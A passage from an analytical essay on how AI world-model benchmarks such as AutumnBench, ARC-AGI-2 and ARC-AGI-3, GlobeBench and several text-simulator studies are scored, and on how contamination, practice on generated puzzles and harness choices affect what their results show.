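where S is the set of states, A the actions, O the observations, T the rule for how actions change the state, and Ω the rule for what the model gets to see. It receives no rewards and may reset the world to its starting state whenever it likes. When it decides to move on, the protocol picks a specific question ξ and builds a second environment from the first:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

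Here M′ is the altered environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps allowed. For the question about fog, M′ is the same pond with the observations hidden. For the question about the changed rule, T changes at the time specified by ξ.

Since the model gets no reward while it explores, it cannot learn a winning habit and repeat it in the test. Scoring uses only the model's behavior, so the evaluator doesn't need its activations or token probabilities, and people can take the same test.

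AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. The player can press one of four arrow keys, click on a cell, or do nothing. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results. Each world has three kinds of task, for a total of 129 problems.

| Task | What the player has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a sequence with parts hidden, then pick the missing part of the last frame from six options | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
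| Change detection | Play on while one rule changes, and name the first step at which it changed | 1 for the exact step, less if late, 0 if early |
| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets | 1 for reaching it, otherwise 0 |

Guessing solves one in six masked-frame problems, and a player who always reports a change late can still earn partial credit, so a low score on these two tasks may not reflect any understanding.

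Players also learn which kind of task is coming before they explore, though not the details. A player who expects a planning task can look for ways to move things around and ignore the rest. The models worked on one problem at a time, and each person got five problems of the same kind. Good scores on all three tasks would therefore not show that a single exploration had produced a representation that works for all three.

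### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People outperformed all five models in every environment and on every kind of task.

The human score needs careful interpretation, though, because it is the 80th percentile of the results from the 20 people who attempted each problem. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile to represent an average person who was actually trying, since online participants vary a lot in effort. On a problem scored 0 or 1, the human score is 1 whenever at least five of the 20 people succeed. If every person had a 40% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, the overall human score would be about 95%. Warrier and colleagues ran each model only once per problem to save money, so a model with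 the same 40% chance would score about 40%.

So the size of the gap is hard to interpret, and some of it comes from comparing a good human attempt with an ordinary model run. It would be fairer to give the models 20 runs and take the same percentile, or to compare their single runs with the median person. Neither change seems likely to have erased a lead that appeared in all 43 environments, but either could have shrunk it considerably. A model's score on one kind of task also has a standard error of up to about 8 points, because each task has 43 problems and the model ran once on each.

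A reset lets a player run a controlled experiment by repeating the same actions from the same starting point, changing one of them, and seeing what differs. People tended to do roughly this. Warrier and colleagues measured the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order before and after a reset, and found an average overlap of 0.637 for people and 0.188 to 0.360 for the models. Claude 4 Sonnet went without resetting in 31 of the 43 environments, and o3 in only three.

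Another of their figures is less persuasive. Resets and doing nothing each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of every model's. But the count includes each distinct action only once and treats clicks on different cells as different actions, so a person who reset ten times would seem to add only one. The gap may mainly reflect that models clicked on more cells. Doing nothing was also automatic for people, because their display advanced by itself at 3 to 8 frames per second while they thought, whereas the models had no clock.

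The models' written reasoning also showed that, in masked-frame problems, they sometimes noticed that an observation contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered from those rules. Warrier and colleagues suggest that better experiments and better revision of beliefs would both narrow the gap, but they say it would take a separate experiment to establish whether resets cause better learning.

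Warrier and colleagues also compared scores with cost. In 25 environments, scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive, but in the other 18 they did not. They take this as a sign of limits that more computation won't fix. But they compared five models from four developers, so the results can't show how any one model would perform with more computation.

AutumnBench's environments are also not entirely new to the models. They include Atari-like games, simulations of growing plants, and Nim, in which players take objects from piles. Nim's winning strategy was published over a century ago, so a model that recognises the game has little to discover. The change-detection task helps offset this, because a player who relies on the familiar rules will miss the moment when one of them stops applying.

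All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. On a similar test, the best score rose from below 1% to 100% in under eight months.

### How the ARC puzzles became familiar

That test belongs to the ARC-AGI series, the best-documented case of invented tasks losing their novelty. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, keeps the official test puzzles private. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses harder rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in the original version.

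Puzzles of this design remained difficult for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), language models without a reasoning stage still do poorly even on the original puzzles.

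While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the model had written "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In ARC's own colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. A random assignment of ARC's ten colours to the digits would match both one time in 90. In its review of the year's results, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data was so well represented in the model that it could recognise the format from the layout of the numbers alone.

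ARC Prize went further and argued that models were overfitting to both versions of the test. It claimed that a reasoning model can do well on private puzzles it has never seen if they are similar enough to the public ones and the model has trained on a great many of those. ARC Prize believed that this was happening, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that it was helping models to solve the puzzles, though it was unsure how much.

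These admissions matter because a model's knowledge of the colour code is strong evidence that it has seen ARC material, but only weak evidence that this helped it solve the puzzles. ARC publishes training puzzles for people to use, and any program that displays one has to contain the code. A model could have learned the code from such programs without practising any puzzles. An evaluator could learn more by giving the model the same private puzzles with the digits assigned to different colours, so that 3 no longer stands for green. Almost all the rules would still apply. If the score fell, familiarity with the format would be a likely reason, much as with the renamed actions in Blocksworld.

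At least some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles require no prior exposure to similar puzzles. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains only on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

### New items from a known generator

The technical report explains how a developer could make private puzzles familiar to a model without seeing any of them. The developer asks the model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats. This loop can produce millions of puzzles. Anything that writes test items according to a pattern, whether a program, a model or a team with settled habits, is a generator in this sense.

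A constructed example shows why fresh items give little protection here. Suppose that every puzzle combines three operations from a list of 30, such as "mirror the shape", "fill the enclosed area" and "keep only the largest object". The number of possible combinations is

30 · 29 · 28 / (3 · 2 · 1) = 4,060

A developer who generates a million puzzles will cover each combination about 246 times. The grids need never repeat, since a 10 by 10 grid with ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings. A search of the training data for copies of the test puzzles would find none, even though the model would have been trained on every rule in the test hundreds of times.

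Real ARC puzzles are more varied than this because people write them one by one. But they still reflect an author's taste, and a few hundred public examples reveal much of it. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with half of a puzzle set showed the same effect. AutumnBench is also vulnerable to it. Its environments are short programs in a public language, and the software to run them is public, so anyone can have a model write ten thousand more.

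Whether this practice counts as contamination depends on the claim being tested, as with prior knowledge of Manhattan. Practice is a fair way to learn to solve ARC-style puzzles, but it spoils a test of whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. The Foundation regards the gains of reasoning models as real progress despite the new kind of overfitting, which it says became possible only because models can now adapt to puzzles some distance from their training data.

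### Games without instructions

The Foundation responded with a new format, ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes as 135 hand-made games. The Decoder reported that only 25 were open to the public at launch in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones.

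The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventional meanings, such as green for "go". They also kept the games' informal names private, because a name might reveal the idea. To make sure that no level after the introductory one could be solved by luck, they ran programs that act at random for up to a million steps. This guards against the equivalent of the program that always answers "stay".

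To keep the games different from one another, the *ARC-AGI-3* report uses a test based on program length. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lengths of programs that each solve one game, and L₁₂ the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

L₁₂ ≤ ½ (L₁ + L₂)

If each program has 200 lines, a joint solution of 200 lines or fewer is a warning that the games share most of their mechanics. This check is less likely to catch a shared design habit, such as hiding the target pattern in a corner, which takes one line of code but saves many minutes for a player who knows it.

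The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. Only actions in the game count, not reasoning. A score of 100% means matching the human baseline on every level of every game, which an ordinary person doesn't do. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. The statement that people can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two people solved each one. As on AutumnBench, the evaluator chooses what counts as "human level", and here that level is roughly twice the average tester's estimated score.

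### Below 1%, then 100%

In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. On games outside the public set, GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why the scores were so low, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models on public games. AI agents did the initial analysis, and people checked the findings.

The most common problem was that the models identified what an action did but never turned it into a rule they could use. They learned some transitions without forming a model of the world. In one game, Opus had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should rotate the container before pouring to copy the target pattern.

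The models also mistook the games for others they knew, citing Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several more in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and used its actions trying controls that didn't exist. Gu and colleagues had found something similar in SynthWorlds, where real names sometimes lowered models' scores even when the models were given all the documents. In both cases stored knowledge lowered the score, so a low score on an invented world doesn't always mean that the model had nothing to recall.

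Winning a level also didn't prove that a model understood the game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. Opus kept clicking on the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching places.

The scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these, among many others.

| Model | Date, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
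|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to the games by itself. Many models may have practised the older format and not the newer one, or exploring a game may take abilities that a static puzzle never uses. The list also gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the software used to obtain it, and that software has a very large effect on the score.

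### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

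OpenAI was the first to raise this issue. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most 42 past frames, even at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

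In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both harnesses on games outside the public set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

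The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both setups use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but made no real difference with the adapter, presumably because a model that loses its reasoning every turn has to spend effort rebuilding it. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

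The Foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. On the Foundation's general list, which presumably uses the adapter scores for these models, Fable 5.2 is behind GPT-6.2 with 97.72%. Whether GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 is better at learning new games therefore depends on the harness.

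Neither harness gives the model any facts about the games, so the adapter's higher score is legitimate. It measures what the model can learn about a world when it can retain its earlier reasoning, which is how OpenAI deploys its models. The Standard harness also requires the model to write notes good enough to rebuild its understanding from. That ability is worth measuring, and the harness treats providers alike, but a low score can't show that the model failed to form a world model, because it may have formed one and then lost it.

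Custom harnesses, by contrast, can include advice from their designers. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games in July, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues reported these results themselves, and the Foundation has not verified them. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which favours high scores. A team that can see the 25 public games while developing a harness can also adjust it to those games, even without changing the model's weights.

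Schema also makes it less clear where the world model is, because the explicit rules are outside the network, in a program that the model wrote and can run. By the definition used here, the program still counts as the model's representation if the model produced it from its own observations. But the software is partly responsible for keeping it consistent with the evidence.

### Ability, harness or practice

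Better models, better harnesses, and training on similar games could each have raised the scores. The harness effect is the easiest to establish because the model's weights stay the same. Better harnesses added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, about 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's, and between 36 and 60 to GPT-6 Astra's, depending on the reasoning effort.

The harness can't explain the rest of the gain. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and OpenAI's description of the July harness matches the Standard one. If the two are the same, something about the model changed. ARC Prize emphasises ability. It reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, stating the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI's July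 explanation was about the harness, and its post does not mention training on similar games.

Such training was certainly possible. By the time GPT-5.5 was current, people and programs had played more than a million ARC-AGI-3 games. The Foundation had published replays with the models' reasoning and released its analysis package, for which it had written a strategy for each public game. A game with a clear winning condition also suits the loop of generating, solving and checking that the technical report described for the older puzzles. Practice would help in just the area where Astra did best. Someone who has played hundreds of games in a genre wastes few actions finding out what the buttons do, so a score based on actions reflects experience with the genre as well as skill in exploring.

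This argument rests on opportunity, and the evidence against it is a little more concrete. If the Schema results hold up, the GPT-5.6 weights that scored 13.3% on the public games in July could already master nearly all of them with a different procedure. That would mean most of the necessary ability existed before the September models appeared, and later training may have taught models to do unprompted what Schema made them do. Over the same months, models also made large advances in other areas, which practice on grid games cannot explain. Faisal reports that the Foundation's own team said AI-produced mathematical proofs draw on the same capabilities as the games.

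OpenAI's examples from other games are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, but players have documented that game exhaustively, so the test is contaminated. A randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff, is better evidence, although the sequel shares much with its predecessor.

The rise probably reflects a large harness effect, a real gain in ability, and some effect of practice, though nobody outside the companies can estimate how much practice contributed. The scores support the claim that these models can learn the rules of ARC-style games by playing them, including games they have never seen. They don't show whether the models would do as well on a kind of game that nobody had trained them for.

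### What the safeguards protect

ARC Prize has stated that, because of a hidden hold-out set, "these games can't be memorized". This is true of the individual games as long as the set stays hidden. However, testing a commercial model requires sending every frame to the company's servers, where the company could in principle keep them. Competition entries avoid this risk because they run offline on the organiser's machines. Even if the set never leaks, models can still be trained on other games of the same kind. ARC Prize acknowledges this when it advises making private sets differ in kind from any public examples.

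Following that advice makes scores harder to interpret, because people learn what a benchmark measures from its public examples, and the problem grows as the private set differs more from them. Differences in difficulty can also be mistaken for differences in familiarity, so the private games need to be tested separately on people.

Generating fresh items is cheap and stops answers from leaking, but as the example of the 4,060 combinations shows, it leaves the generator's habits in place. An evaluator who wants to measure their effect could have a second, unconnected team design games in a different style, and compare an older and a newer model on both, with the same harness:

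practice effect ≈ gain on the known kind − gain on the new kind

If the newer model gained 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 and 40 on the new games, up to 15 points of the ARC-AGI-3 gain could be due to practice. This assumes that the two sets are about equally difficult and that neither model scores close to 0 or 100%, where scores can't fully reflect improvement. AutumnBench could be the second set for models not trained on it.

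Changed rules are a stronger protection because recall then produces errors that the evaluator can recognise. A game might look exactly like Sokoban but require the player to pull the boxes instead of pushing them. A model that relies on the resemblance will keep pushing and fail in a way that a model with no theory of the game would not. Change detection in AutumnBench uses the same principle within a session. The protection wears off once developers train on deceptive lookalikes, although a model that has learned not to rely on resemblances has learned something general.

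Disclosure is the only safeguard that directly addresses prior training on similar tasks. OpenAI told the Foundation in 2024 that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, but gave no further details. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) discloses more about a system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The system trained no weights on the test games and had no learned policy for exploring. Each agent recorded confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files as it played. But one chosen entry in each competition used weights from reinforcement learning, and the system was built to support such training on recordings of its own runs. An evaluator would want to know which games those recordings came from, because a system can exclude the test games and still train extensively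 on similar ones.

A useful disclosure would therefore cover the public games, any generated games and how the developer made them, and whether anyone tuned the harness on the public set. Readers would still have to trust the developer, who may not know everything the model was trained on when replays and strategies circulate on the web and end up in the next training corpus.

The Foundation's most effective remedy so far has been to change the format entirely, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Models are least familiar with a new format at release, so the earliest scores are the cleanest evidence of how they handle unfamiliar worlds. For ARC-AGI-3, those scores were also the most distorted by a harness that discarded the models' reasoning. Evaluators should therefore test models on a new environment at release, using a harness that preserves that reasoning.

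## Judging how far results from a few task types reach

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 covers many games but only one kind of game. Most studies of world models have the same shape, with thousands of items and two or three kinds of question. Anyone who wants to say more than that the model did well on those items has to infer something further:

- To more items of the same type: the model named the frog's pad after each of 1,000 histories, so it will probably name it after the next one.
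- To other task types: it can name the pad, so it can also plan a route to pad 5 or notice that a rule has changed.
- From synthetic worlds to realistic ones: it can follow a frog along a row of pads, so it can follow a parcel through a delivery network.

The 1,000 histories support the first inference well but barely support the other two, because they all end with the same question about the same pond.

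The evaluator partly decides where one task type ends and another begins. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus ask what counts as "the same type" when a neural network generalises. The designer has one definition in mind, and a network that gives an unexpected answer may have generalised well under a different one. Even "legal next move" can be one type or several. The chess model that made an illegal move in 17% of games against one opponent did so in 97% of games against another.

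### Many items, few types

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how little the extra items help. Let μ be the model's average score over all the task types that a claim covers, and let its expected score on type j be μ + bⱼ. Suppose that bⱼ, the amount by which the model does better or worse on that type, has a standard deviation of 0.15, and that single answers, marked 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the evaluator tests k types with n items each, the standard error of the average is

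SE = √(0.15²/k + 0.5²/(k·n))

With 3 types of 400 items, the first term is 0.0075 and the second is 0.0002, so the standard error is about 0.088. An evaluator who treats all 1,200 answers as independent gets 0.5/√1200, or 0.014, which is about one-sixth of that. Unlimited extra items of the same three types would only lower the standard error to 0.087.

The 95% interval is wider still, because the evaluator has to estimate the spread between types from only three numbers. To allow for this, the evaluator uses the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which means multiplying the standard error by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96.

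| Design, 1,200 items in each case | Standard error | 95% interval for the average over types | 95% interval for one new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 types of 400, wrongly pooled | 0.014 | ±0.03 | not available |
| 3 types of 400 | 0.088 | ±0.38 | ±0.75 |
| 30 types of 40 | 0.031 | ±0.06 | ±0.31 |

If the three task types average 0.70, the true average could be anywhere from 0.32 to 1. Spreading the same number of items over 30 types gives a usable estimate. Even then, as the last column shows, the model's score on a new type could easily be 0.3 above or below the average, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model for one particular job.

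These intervals are optimistic because they assume randomly chosen task types. Researchers choose types that a program can generate and mark, and these are probably more alike than the tasks people care about. AutumnBench's three types, for example, all concern small grid worlds.

The third inference has a further problem if realistic tasks are harder for the model than synthetic ones by some fixed amount d. Results from every synthetic type leave out d, so averaging over more types doesn't correct for it. The formula doesn't include d either, and the only way to estimate it is to test some realistic tasks.

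### Three questions about pulleys

Real task types can easily differ by more than 0.15, even within one small domain. Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested models on pulley systems in *LLM world models are mental*. Psychologists have long used these systems to study how people picture machinery. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but pulls twice as much rope. The models received each system as source code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, not as a picture.

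In the first study, the models had to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, which ranged from 1 to 5. The diagrams included pulleys that only redirect the rope, parts unconnected to the system, and variations in irrelevant features like ceiling height. In the second study, the models saw two systems with the same number of pulleys and had to choose the one with the greater mechanical advantage. One system worked, and the other had its parts scattered at random. The third study made the useless system harder to spot by connecting its parts in a plausible way that transferred no force to the weight.

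| Model | Exact advantage | Working or scattered | Working or connected but useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 71.3% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 80.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Vision | 23.1% | 79.2% | not tested |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

If Robertson and Wolff had stopped after their second study, they could have reported that language models represent how a machine fits together, but the third study alone would have suggested that the models don't. The ranking of the models also changed with the task, as GPT-4o was the best at estimating mechanical advantage and the worst at spotting scattered parts.

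In the first study, the models' estimates rose with the true advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o (R² = 0.42), but the number of pulleys was the best predictor of the estimates. When the analysis controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, the true advantage had a clear positive effect only for GPT-4o. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models mostly counted pulleys. Counting can make estimates partly right because systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater advantage, but it can't help when both systems have the same number.

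GPT-4o scored 55.3% in the third study, slightly but significantly above chance (p = 0.037). Robertson and Wolff checked whether the effect was real by swapping the left and right systems. A model that understood some of the pairs should do well on those pairs in both positions, but the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated (−0.28). They treat the 55.3% score as a statistical accident.

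The studies differ in more than the drawings, however. The question in the second study was about mechanical advantage, while the question in the third was which system would move the block with less force. The third study also counted "equal" as a wrong answer, so a score near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model was guessing. In the first study, each model had about 4,000 trials, but these used only 810 diagrams, all variations on ten basic systems. The regression treated the 810 diagrams as independent, so its standard errors are probably too small.

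Robertson and Wolff write that they did not test whether their findings generalise, and that the models may have seen similar material in training. They suggest levers and gear trains as next steps. All four models are now very old, so current models may well do better on all three questions.

### The same spread in newer models

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) found that models released this year did much better on some task types than on others. In each of its 1,632 tasks, a model reads the record of an interaction with software, a game or another environment, and predicts how the environment will respond to one more action. The tasks cover five domains and 19 skills. Averaged over 20 models, the success rate was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when its effects spread to objects it didn't name.

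GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6% and Grok 4.6 second with 28.1%, a difference of 350 tasks. Of these, 272 come from a group of 952 tasks in which the effects spread and the deciding event lies more than 40 turns back. Astra passed 33.5% of that group and Grok, by subtraction, about 5%. On the other 680 tasks, Astra scored about 72% and Grok about 61%. Astra's overall lead could therefore range from 11 to 29 points, depending on the proportion of each kind of task in the benchmark.

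The fall from 43.5% to 5.1% can't be attributed to spreading changes alone. Nearly all the tasks with spreading changes belong to one family of long, computer-generated records, so they also differ from the easy tasks in length and construction. Saban and colleagues therefore use these categories to describe parts of the data, not as a controlled comparison.

### Five text environments

A study with several environments can test the second inference more directly, by checking whether something learned in one helps in another. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models to act as simulators. Given the history so far and an agent's next action, the simulator writes the environment's response. The five environments were ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (online shopping) and StableToolBench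 (calling software tools).

The table gives the percentage of responses that exactly matched the real one. It also gives a consistency ratio, which is the success rate of actions chosen in the simulator and replayed in the real environment, divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio, Qwen2.5-7B |
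|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | single-turn |

The fine-tuned model averages 79.4, but the five scores have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the 95% interval for the average is about ±26. Exact matching exaggerates the spread because it can mark a correct TextWorld or StableToolBench response wrong for using different words. The consistency ratio doesn't depend on exact wording, and WebShop still differs from the other tasks on it. The simulator was poor at generating plausible search results, and when the researchers supplied real ones at the start, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

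Li and colleagues also tested the ALFWorld simulator on altered layouts and new types of room. Agents succeeded in the simulator about as often as in the real environment, which suggests that it had learned how actions work and wasn't just repeating the layouts it had seen. This is good evidence for the first inference and for a slightly broader one. But in ALFWorld the simulator receives a full description of the starting state, so its prompt already contained the new layout. The rules for opening drawers and putting things in fridges also stay the same when a kitchen is rearranged.

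A further experiment compared training on one environment with training on several together, using 1,000 recorded episodes from each. Mixing generally helped, most of all in TextWorld and WebShop, so some of what the model learned in one environment was useful in another. It is unclear whether the model transferred an understanding of actions and consequences or became better at writing replies in a particular format. In the environments that gained, the agent and the environment take turns, while StableToolBench, where separate training worked better, has only a single turn. A stricter test would be to leave one environment out of the mix and test the model on it.

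All five environments were already public, and TextWorld dates from 2018, so the base models' training data could have included the environments' code, documentation or records of people playing them. This world-level contamination might explain both why the models needed little training and why mixing improved their results. That possibility considerably weakens any claim that the models learned the rules of a new world, but it hardly affects the claim that a language model can learn to simulate these environments.

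The agent's behaviour also affects the results. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training it on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised this to 0.81. The underlying success rates are low (6.2% and 10.3%, against 12.6% in the real environment), so the improvement is smaller than the ratios make it look. It is still reasonable for a test to vary the agent. Similarly, the choice of training games decided whether an Othello model recovered the rules.

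### A single invented game

A study with only one environment can't measure how much results vary between environments. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) invented a two-player game called FLUX for *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. It is played on a row of five numbers. Each turn, a player doubles a number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total passes 20. If neither player has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

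Alaswad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent for 30,000 games in a simulator of FLUX. Against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent won 79% of games and the language models won 11%. Invalid moves accounted for the rest. The researchers consider this consistent with their view that language models struggle to track a changing state, while an agent that works with explicit states can plan ahead.

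The trained agent had 30,000 practice games before the comparison, and the language models had none. Another result in the same study also casts doubt on the explanation. A hand-written rule that looks one move ahead, playing as the Amplifier, beat the trained agent in all 1,000 games. In the same role, the language models won 10 to 16% of their games, about the same as random moves (10.5%). They clearly played badly, but an inability to plan many moves ahead can't be the reason, since the hand-written rule can't do that either and never lost.

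Alaswad and colleagues say that their experiment is a case study and that one environment cannot establish a gap across other tasks or kinds of agent. Their title is much bolder, and people who cite the study may remember only the title and the 79%.

### The argument over microworlds

Researchers had a similar argument about toy worlds half a century ago. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) defended them with the example of an engineer who first assumes that a machine has perfectly rigid parts and no friction, and calculates that it offers infinite resistance at a certain frequency. The engineer takes this absurd result as a sign that the real machine has a resonance nearby, and studies the resonance with a slightly more complicated model. Minsky and Papert called such a simplified model a "micro-world". They considered it useful even though almost everything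 one says in it would be false of the real world. They planned to build a collection of micro-worlds and eventually learn how to "knit them together".

The best-known product of this programme was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that followed typed English commands about toy blocks. Hubert Dreyfus attacked the approach in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation: AI at an impasse* (1981). A critic quoted in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) complained that SHRDLU's domain had been "stripped of anything that could ever require genuine wit or understanding".

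Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave the fullest version of the objection. They distinguished a universe, which is a set of connected facts, from a world, which also includes the purposes, skills and practices that make those facts matter to people. The business world and the theatre grow out of one everyday world, and nobody can understand them without it. A blocks world is only a small universe. On this view, combining many of them would never produce the everyday world, because each one leaves out these purposes, skills and practices.

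They were criticizing AI built from hand-written facts and rules, and language models acquired much of their everyday knowledge in a completely different way. But the objection still applies to tests. In the pond task, every call matters and the evaluator has said what to keep track of. Someone following a parcel through a delivery company's emails has to work out which emails matter, and adding more pond tasks won't test that ability.

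Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, connects the old dispute to the simulated environments of current research and names the assumption behind both as "separability", the idea that handling the whole world divides into handling various parts of it. A claim about a task can also rest on "exhaustivity", the assumption that the task brings out everything there is to an ability. Without that assumption, a good score only shows the ability *as that task requires it*. For example, a model that tracks a frog in the pond has shown state tracking only for one object, with complete information and five possible states.

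Minsky and Papert's engineer knew where the simple model goes wrong, and so trusted it near one frequency and ignored what it implied elsewhere. Most benchmarks come without this kind of information. A synthetic test would be much easier to interpret if its makers could say which of its results carry over to realistic tasks.

### Synthetic tasks as unit tests

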